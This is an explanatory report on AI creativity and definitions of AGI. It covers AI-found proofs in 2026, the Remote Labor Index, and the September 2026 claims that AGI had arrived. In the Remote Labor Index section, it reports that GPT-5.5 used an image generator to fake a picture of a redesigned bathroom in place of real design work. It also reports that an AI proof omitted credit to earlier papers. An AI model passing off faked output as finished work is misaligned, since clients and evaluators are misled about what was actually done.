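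A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither side had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable wrote very little before answering and could not search the web. The objection is reasonable, and the gap might shrink if both had more time. A more basic limitation is that the benchmark measures agreement with experts before anyone has done the research. Given what Si and colleagues found, we should expect some of the experts' favourites to fail. A model with better taste than the experts would lose marks on *TASTE* for every pair where it correctly disagreed with them.

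### A move in Go and a better multiplication

Discoveries avoid some of these problems, because other people can check whether they work. The most famous early example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The program placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play so early. It had learned from human games to estimate how likely a person was to make any given move, and it put the chance of this one at about 1 in 10,000. It made the move anyway because its search suggested that the move would help it win, which it did. (Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo considered just as unlikely.)

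In Boden's terms, move 37 was exploration because it found an unexpected possibility within fixed rules. People could judge its value without debate because the rules of Go determine who wins.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applied a similar approach to computer programs. Language models proposed changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scored the results, and the system used the best versions as starting points for further changes. It found a method of multiplying two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49 came from applying a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three-quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

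AlphaEvolve is an unusually pure example of search combined with judgement. People supplied much of that judgement by choosing each problem and writing a program that could score any answer. The system could not have helped with a question whose answers nobody knew how to score.

### The unit distance problem, step by step

The discoveries of 2026 did not need such a scoring program, because general-purpose models wrote complete proofs. The first major discovery concerned a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946: if you place *n* points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that with nine points, a line gives 8 pairs and a three-by-three grid gives 12.

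A large square grid of *n* points with a spacing of one unit has about 2*n* pairs of points one unit apart, because each point has four neighbours at that distance and each pair contains two points. A finer grid has more such pairs. With a spacing of 1/5, each point is one unit from four points straight across or up and down, and also from eight points that are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, since (3/5)<sup>2</sup> + (4/5)<sup>2</sup> = 1. That makes 12 neighbours and about 6*n* pairs. A spacing of 1/65 gives 36 neighbours and about 18*n* pairs, but the grid then needs several thousand points to cover one square unit.

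Erdős showed that the best spacings give about *n*<sup>1 + *C*/log log *n*</sup> pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the total grows only slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and most experts agreed. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1 + *δ*</sup> pairs, for some fixed *δ* above zero and infinitely many values of *n*. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that *δ* could be 0.014. Even a *δ* this small exceeds Erdős's shrinking term once *n* is large enough, so the new arrangements then have more pairs than his.

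Nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a shorter version of it, published by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Leaving out the technical conditions, their version works like this:

1. Treat each point as a complex number, a number of the form *a* + *bi* where *i* is the square root of −1. The step of three across and four up becomes (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has length 1.
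2. This step comes from factorising the prime 5. Among numbers of the form *a* + *bi* with whole *a* and *b*, 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4*i*)/5.
3. Replace these numbers with a larger system, called a number field, in which an ordinary prime such as 101 splits into many pairs of factors. Each pair offers several choices, and the choices multiply, so the number of possible steps of length 1 can grow exponentially with the size of the system. The denominators stay the same.
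4. The numbers in the larger system form a regular lattice in a space with many dimensions. Take a block of this lattice and project it onto a plane. Steps of length 1 in the right places become pairs of points one unit apart.
5. Show that suitable number fields of ever larger size exist, without their lattices becoming too sparse. Number theorists had known how to do this since the 1960s.

Much of this was already familiar to specialists. Mathematicians had used the same families of number fields to pack spheres and design error-correcting codes, and the argument for finding many steps resembles one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Alon and colleagues identify the use of ever larger fields as a new ingredient. Erdős's grid corresponds to one small field, and earlier work on counting such steps had also kept the field fixed. The model wrote in its reasoning that the best arrangements might need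 enormously complicated numbers, and raised the possibility that this was "a source of possible counterexamples".

The proof is a clear case of what Boden calls combination, because it uses deep number theory to answer a simple question about points on a plane. It also explores a known space by generalising Erdős's grid. Transformation is hard to find in it, because the model contradicted the common belief that Erdős was right without needing to change any rule of geometry or number theory. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything "fundamentally new" and had "executed like an amazing mathematician".

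The idea was still historically new, and so H-creative. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, thought it showed that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, told Scientific American that the same group would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one. She may be right, but nobody had, partly because most people were trying to prove the conjecture. The model showed a little judgement in looking for a counterexample instead.

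People made the larger choices. Erdős posed the problem, and OpenAI's staff gave it to the model as part of a collection of his questions. Wood also complained that the proof failed to credit very similar ideas in earlier papers, and said this would be "professional malpractice" by a human who knew those papers. Missing credits make it harder to judge how much of an AI's work is new, because readers have to find its sources themselves.

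### A counterexample anyone can check

Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which are rules for turning one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one.

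Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quotes the counterexample, which turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three numbers:

- (1 + *xy*)<sup>3</sup>*z* + *y*<sup>2</sup>(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)<sup>2</sup>*z* + 3*xy*<sup>2</sup>(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*<sup>2</sup>*y* − *x*<sup>3</sup>*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), so it cannot be reversed. A reader can check this by hand. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that the two-dimensional case remains open.

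Finding the map was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that a general polynomial of this size has 120 adjustable coefficients, far fewer than the conditions they would have to satisfy. Trying polynomials at random would almost certainly have failed. Other mathematicians have since explained geometrically why the example works, but they already had the example to study.

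The question again came from a person. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) records that Alpöge's announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

### Proofs too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. The positions of the zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the problem. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude failed, but improved a long-standing result on what fraction of the zeros must lie on the line.

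On November 20, Alpöge announced a complete proof that he had found with Claude. He published it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The proof has 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers.

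No version of the proof is readable by a person. Alpöge's attempt at one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). We know that the hypothesis is true but not yet why, and nobody can say which of Boden's kinds of creativity produced the proof. Its 17 million lines might contain a transformative idea, or they might combine known methods.

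Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated December 4. The conjecture was that any four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously, as if both were made of rubber, must also match it smoothly, without creases. The Lean proof establishes one counterexample, while the papers argue that there are infinitely many, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

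The model proved the result in two ways, and the ideas behind one proof are easier to trace. Kim Morrison, who had helped develop "lasagna modules" as a tool for studying such spaces, recognised them in OpenAI's papers. Morrison (2026) explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that the proof using them follows a research programme that people had already begun, and that the Lean proof covers the other route. The lasagna-module proof looks like exploration of a conceptual space that human mathematicians had opened. Boden considers most great human work to be of this kind too.

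### Whose discovery?

It can be hard to establish that an AI had an idea first. In September 2026, OpenAI's internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins had been circulating among mathematicians before the announcement, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

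Suppose a chemist discusses an unpublished idea for a catalyst with a chatbot. Months later, the company that runs the chatbot announces that its AI agents have found the same catalyst.

If the chemist's conversation never reached the agents or their training data, they may have rediscovered the catalyst independently, as human scientists often do. The idea would then be new to the AI but not in history. Either way, the AI would deserve less credit if the company's staff steered the agents towards it. The catalyst's value might also be uncertain until someone tested it in a factory. In mathematics, by contrast, a proof of a famous conjecture is valuable as soon as it is correct.

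### What a solved problem is evidence of

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration on September 11, 2026, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and that mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. AI companies treat these problems as a benchmark and produce answers much faster than anyone can absorb them. The medallists fear that this could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas, and that AI-conceived ideas will never become fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop them.

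Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed in one of the *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He argued that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they have not fully understood, and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. He added that if famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, that is itself a discovery. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agreed that understanding matters more than results, but pointed out that universities have for decades rewarded mathematicians for producing papers, and wrote that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at it.

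These replies are fair where the mathematical profession is concerned, but the medallists' point about proxies still matters for judging AI because it resembles the earlier problem with human psychological tests. People who solved a great problem nearly always understood the subject, so a solution was good evidence of understanding. We do not yet know how good that evidence is for AI. The unit distance proof is encouraging because mathematicians could digest it quickly and, as Quanta Magazine reports, substantially improved the result within weeks. Thomas Bloom, who helped check it, gave "a moderated yes" when he asked himself whether it had taught people something new about the problem. Mathematicians have so far learned much less from the Riemann proof.

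There is less evidence about whether AI systems can pose problems. People had asked all of these famous questions long before AI answered them. A model does have to pose smaller questions to itself during a long proof, as in the remark about number fields in the unit distance reasoning. Claude's progress on the zeros of Riemann's function also came out of a failed attempt at something else. But posing an entirely new problem requires seeing why it would be worth solving, whereas a question that helps to answer a given problem already has a purpose.

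Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and has since taken a job at Google DeepMind, suggested in his prize lecture that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, proposing conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs, Plus Magazine reports. A computer could print millions of conjectures overnight, but good ones are harder to produce. Erdős posed thousands of questions, and few are as well known as the one about unit distances. Researchers could test whether an AI can pose good problems by publishing its questions anonymously and seeing which ones mathematicians take up. That would take years, but it would test judgement in a way that no benchmark with an answer key can.

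## General intelligence as the ability to do paid work

A system is AGI under definitions based on paid work if it can do the work that employers and clients pay people to do. These definitions give almost no weight to the ability to pose mathematical problems, because hardly anyone earns a living that way.

### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his requirement that AI programs be able to perform "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". He would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of these jobs that machines could do acceptably. The sample jobs in his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner, so a machine without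 a body could not do them all.

MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks this test as harder than Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree. Passing the employment test in full would be harder, since no graduate can do every job.

Nilsson wanted engineers to pass his employment test by building general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any job, rather than a separate machine for each occupation. But the fraction of jobs that machines can do doesn't distinguish between the two approaches.

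### The terms of OpenAI's definition

The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI's April 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The meaning of AGI has also mattered financially because it affected OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

"Highly autonomous" excludes tools. A spreadsheet adds up figures better than any accountant, but someone has to enter them and decide what to add. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and even employees ask questions and have managers who check their work. A system can probably ask a client one question about a logo and still be autonomous enough, but not if it needs help at every step. The Charter doesn't specify how much autonomy is enough.

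"Outperform" could refer to quality alone or to quality for the price. A system that writes slightly better contracts than a lawyer, at a hundred times the cost, outperforms her only in the first sense. Todd seems closer to the second when he says that you would have to prefer hiring an AI over a person for almost any job. A strict reading of the word also excludes a machine that exactly matches people at everything, which most breadth definitions would accept.

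"Economically valuable" work usually means work that someone pays for. That includes nursing and roofing, and the Charter makes no exception for physical work. Todd sets separate milestones for AI that can do most remote work and AI that can do most work of every kind. He also excludes tasks that people value partly because a human does them, such as some kinds of art. Excluding them makes sense when measuring ability, but it is hard to justify on economic grounds because people pay for such work. Chess fans, for example, pay to watch human players even though computers play better.

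OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also defines AGI, but without mentioning work, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system that surpassed people at every mental task could meet this definition but fail the Charter's if most paid work were manual.

### Most of what?

"Most" presumably means more than half, but it needs a unit. The invented figures below describe an economy with four workers who each work 40 hours a week.

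| Worker | Hourly wage | Tasks in the job | Tasks AI does better | Weekly hours on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | $25 | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| Lawyer | $100 | 10 | 8 | 30 |
| Nurse | $40 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Cleaner | $15 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The AI's share of the work depends on what we count:

- **Tasks:** 21 of 30, or 70%
- **Whole jobs:** 1 of 4, or 25%
- **Hours:** 76 of 160, or 47.5%
- **Wages:** $4,240 of $7,200, or 59%

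The same AI therefore does "most" of the work by tasks or wages, but not by jobs or hours.

The number of tasks is the least reliable of these measures, because it depends on how finely someone divides the work. If we split the cleaner's two tasks into 14, the AI's share drops from 70% to 50%. The AI's share of wages can also fall because the AI makes work cheaper, even if it remains just as capable. If competition from the AI cuts the lawyer's wage to $30 an hour, the AI's share of all wages falls to 49%, and it no longer meets the definition.

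Counting whole jobs is a demanding test, because a system can do well on most of a job's tasks and still be unable to hold the job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from their own work at Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models earned 65% of the available marks on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

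### The Remote Labor Index

The most direct attempt to measure how much paid work AI can do is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It uses 240 freelance projects that people complete on a computer, mostly past work bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include animation, architecture, music, product design and data analysis. Each consists of a written brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the finished work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

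An AI agent receives the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work. Three human judges then compare the result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Because ties count as successes, this standard is slightly easier to meet than "outperform".

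In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Judges found that 46% of the AI agents' submissions were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. About 18% contained corrupted files.

Even here, the results depend on whether one counts projects or adds up their dollar value. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth only $1,720 of the roughly $144,000 total, or 1.2%. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%), but GPT-5's were worth more ($1,180 against $858).

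Scores rose quickly over the following year:

| Published | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November scores from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

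The early rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better testing conditions as well as better models. In 2025, an AI's attempt at a project cost $2.34 on average. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. It also gave the models more than 30 professional applications and added a second AI agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would.

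An all-or-nothing score can also jump after a small improvement in quality if many projects were already close to acceptable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considers the model's gain on the index large and important, but writes that for most everyday purposes the model is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5, which scored about half as high.

Judging the work is probably harder now than in 2025. The original judges agreed 94% of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly all the work fails. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work improved. Replacing the judges with AI would not help yet. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen.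 To catch this, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right software.

### What the index leaves out

A score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of the world's jobs, as Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, also warns. The final set covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, and Upwork itself offers only a small part of all paid work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded several kinds of work:

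- physical work, such as local photography
- work that needs a team or conversation with the client, such as project management and tutoring
- long-term roles with no defined end
- work on a client's live services, such as testing a website
- work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's position in search results
- most legal work, because the documents contain personal information
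- content writing, because AI could already do many of these projects

Leaving out content writing lowered the early scores, while leaving out teamwork and contact with clients probably raised them. The last two matter a great deal in ordinary employment, where a worker may need to ask what a manager wants. In the 2025 tests, agents were told not to ask questions. This required more independence than most clients expect of a freelancer, but it also meant that the briefs had to contain everything an agent needed to know.

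### Ability or adoption?

The economic definition has two advantages. People can observe whether a machine does a job without first agreeing on what intelligence is. The result also matters in practice, because a machine that can do most paid work could change wages, taxes and the balance of power between workers and employers.

It is difficult to keep both advantages at once. If the law requires a licensed pharmacist to check every prescription, no pharmacy can replace its pharmacists with an AI, even one that makes fewer mistakes than any pharmacist. The opposite happens when a company replaces its call centre staff with a chatbot that is worse but much cheaper. Employment statistics show what employers have adopted, which depends on laws, prices and habits as well as on what the AI can do.

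Morris and colleagues recommend instead judging a system by what it could do if people let it. This fits the word "outperform" better, but someone must then choose a sample of work and test the system on it, so the definition loses some of its advantage over a list of mental abilities. The Remote Labor Index is a good sample of one part of the economy, and its exclusions show how hard it would be to sample the rest.

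Paid work also changes in response to AI. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes research by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang on 49,610 Upwork freelancers. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Hourly rates became a better predictor of who got hired, while education, experience and client ratings became worse predictors. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours. If "economically valuable work" means whatever clients currently pay people to do, every job that AI takes over drops out of the total and new jobs replace it. The Remote Labor Index avoids this by keeping the same projects and their original prices, but those projects will gradually become less typical of what clients want.

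Unpaid abilities hardly count under economic definitions of general intelligence. An hour of childcare is economically valuable if a nanny provides it, but usually not if a parent does, although the child needs the same things from both. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing to a system's share of the world's wages. Economic definitions are therefore a poor way to measure what a mind can do, though this matters less for planning unemployment insurance.

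### Many narrow systems

The Charter uses the plural "systems", so the switchboard of a thousand specialists could qualify if together they covered more than half of paid work.

In 1800, most of the world's workers farmed. Suppose someone had invented separate machines for ploughing, harvesting and milking, each of which worked without supervision and better than any farmhand. Together they would have outperformed humans at most of the economically valuable work of the time, but nobody would call any of them generally intelligent.

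Mazeika and colleagues offer a partial answer. Electronic calculators replaced the people who did arithmetic for a living, but could not do the other jobs those people went on to learn. An AI that automated all current remote work, without simply being fitted to the test, would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs too. This is plausible if one system does all the work, but less convincing if AI does only "most" of it, or if a company can afford to build a new specialist system for each new job.

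A better test would use jobs that did not exist when the developer finished the system, and would forbid the developer from adding anything to it. The thousand specialists would probably fail, while Nilsson's teachable machine could pass. But this test would largely measure transfer and efficient learning, with paid jobs as the tasks.

### Creativity and breadth on the job

The Charter mentions neither creativity nor breadth, but it requires both indirectly because some jobs need them. Doing most paid work requires breadth across occupations, and even a single project can require several abilities. In one architecture project on the Remote Labor Index, the AI has to read a scanned plan, use site photos and measurements, draw an accurate floor plan, suggest furniture layouts and produce realistic pictures of a bathroom. A weakness in any of these can make the whole project fail, so unevenness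 in the abilities a project needs lowers an AI's score on the index more than it would lower an average of separate test scores.

However, a system that can do "most" paid work across the economy could still be unable to do 49% of it. If desk work made up more than half of all wages, a system could meet the definition without being able to handle physical objects.

The few projects that AI agents completed successfully in 2025 were mostly creative ones, such as sound effects for a retro video game, advertisements and logos, so creative work was not their main obstacle. These projects require what Boden calls exploration, within a style the client already understands, and a logo can satisfy a client without changing the history of design.

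The index may also overstate how well AI could replace creative workers as a group. Its judges consider one piece of work at a time, so they would not notice if a model gave many clients similar work. A café owner might be happy with a logo of a steaming cup, but the logo would be worth much less if every café in town received the same one.

A system could do most economically valuable work without ever having an idea that is new to the world. Some scientists, inventors and artists earn their living from such ideas, but they receive a small share of all wages. The system would fall short only if the definition required all economically valuable work, or if it gave work that creates new industries more weight than today's wages do.

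## The September 2026 claim that AGI had arrived

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Both men were describing the same widely tested model, so their claim is a good case for comparing definitions of AGI.

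### What Brockman, Huang and Altman said

Brockman hedged, telling reporters that people might one day look back on this period as when AGI was created and adding, "I think it might be about this model." He thought OpenAI had reached AGI but left others to decide for themselves. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes him describing AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing".

Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that Brockman was making a claim about history. The first smartphone lacked many features of today's phones but still began the smartphone era, and Astra could likewise begin an AGI era without being AGI. On this reading the claim is modest, but it will be years before anyone can show that it is wrong.

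Brockman did give a reason. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he considered Astra's ability to operate a computer particularly important, because the model can work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often faster than any person. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was using OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". (The article attributes this wording to OpenAI's Charter, but the Charter's definition is the one about economically valuable work.)

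Huang made the claim without qualification and did not define AGI. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had declared AGI twice before. On a podcast in March, he had defined it as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, but his September post did not mention this definition. Nvidia had a financial interest in the claim because it had made the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. That interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it does not make the claim false.

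Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently said on a podcast that AGI was "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". OpenAI's official account did not use the term "AGI" at the launch. On the day of Huang's post, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

### The AGI Society's comparison

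The AGI Society, an organisation of researchers that runs a conference and a journal on AGI, published its assessment on September 10. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a test or said how much evidence would be enough. It therefore compared Astra's results with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed.

Some of these tests are old and informal. In the coffee test, proposed by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. In the Piaget-MacGyver Room, it has to solve whatever problems a tester can devise with the objects in a room. Others are closer to a standard exam. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a practical test based on Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure. Their test places an agent in a series of automatically generated environments and can adjust to slow and fast agents.

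The society's main finding was that many of these tests had never been tried on Astra. For the Turing test and the original Lovelace Test, for example, it could list only evidence from earlier GPT models. It concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

Evidence from an earlier model is reasonable for the Turing test, since a newer model is unlikely to be much worse at conversation. It doesn't help with the coffee test, which needs a body. Even a complete set of results would not settle the argument, because the tests measure different things and the society had no rule for combining them.

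### Astra's results outside ARC-AGI

Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 got most of the attention at the launch. Its other results were much more mixed. The table shows some of the scores from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, alongside those of OpenAI's previous leading model and a rival from Anthropic.

| Benchmark | What it asks a model to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
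|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solve research-level mathematics problems | 83.0% | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | carry out long tasks in ordinary computer programs | 65.7% | 72.6% | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | complete long professional tasks on a computer | 53.6% | 59.3% | – |
| AutomationBench | run office workflows across several business applications | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | answer specialists' questions in many academic subjects | – | 57.2% | 65.0% |

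The OSWorld result is a partial score, which gives a model credit for unfinished work, and it covers only tasks that need no internet access. An employer would much prefer a model that finishes 73 tasks out of 100 and fails completely at the rest to one that gets 73% of the way through every task and finishes none, but both could have the same partial score.

The announcement gives no human scores for these benchmarks, so the gap between the mathematics and office-work results does not show how Astra compares with an ordinary adult.

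Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 60.9, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. If a high level of general ability makes Astra AGI, then on this index Fable 5.1 qualifies at least as well, and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly as well. The case that something new happened in September has to rest on particular abilities where Astra improved a great deal, such as learning unfamiliar games and automating office work.

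OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, so everyday performance may be lower. In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported a stronger complaint from independent researchers and benchmark designers, who said that Astra's record scores depended on heavily optimised prompts. That complaint does not fit the ARC-AGI-3 result very well, because the settings that raised that score are general-purpose and available to any customer. Outsiders have less information for judging scores on the benchmarks that OpenAI ran itself.

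### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

The AGI Society's list also included a bet. In December 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks. Marcus and Brundage wrote that success at eight of them would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI:

1. Watch a new film, follow its plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or invented details.
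2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its characters and their motives, including things the text only implies.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries of the kind the *New York Times* publishes, without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without citing imaginary cases.
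6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

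If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide, and it may count a task that nobody has attempted if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count, so the switchboard of a thousand specialists would probably not qualify. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the outcome would not depend on advances in robotics.

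They say the first four tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, the next two need an expert, and the last four "push to the limits" of the most capable people. A system that does the first six perfectly still needs two of the last four, so almost no human could pass. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the well-educated adult standard concrete, but it predates that definition by ten months and is far more demanding. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and accuses critics of moving the goalposts. The objection is fair for the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, but not for the film and novel tasks, because a system that failed those would lack an ability most adults have.

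On the day Astra was released, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten. *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, an anonymous news summary and a weak source, reports that Marcus conceded a few days later that Astra met one or two, but does not specify which. The judges' deadline for deciding falls after the end of 2027.

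Task 10 looks the closest to being completed. OpenAI used Astra to turn its internal model's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem into a form a computer could check. But the terms of the bet suggest a test on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, with success on all 20, and no such result seems to have been published. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to task 4, although its small, wordless games cover far less than "almost any" video game. The major mathematical proofs of 2026 might persuade some judges on task 9. They would have to decide whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery, and whether choosing the problem for the model is more than "little" human involvement.

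### The view that AGI was already here

Some researchers thought AGI had arrived years before the announcement. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called language models AGI in 2023, while accepting that the models of the time had serious flaws. They compared them with ENIAC, the American computer of 1945, which was slow and unreliable but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

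The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues similarly argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that current AI has human-level intelligence. In their view, a general intelligence does not have to be perfect, master every field or work the way a human mind does. No person is good at everything, and we would still say a brilliant physicist has general intelligence even if she spoke no Mandarin.

This argument rebuts many everyday objections to AI, which point to a single embarrassing mistake by a system. It works best for specialised knowledge, where people also have large gaps, and less well for abilities that nearly every healthy adult has, such as forming new memories.

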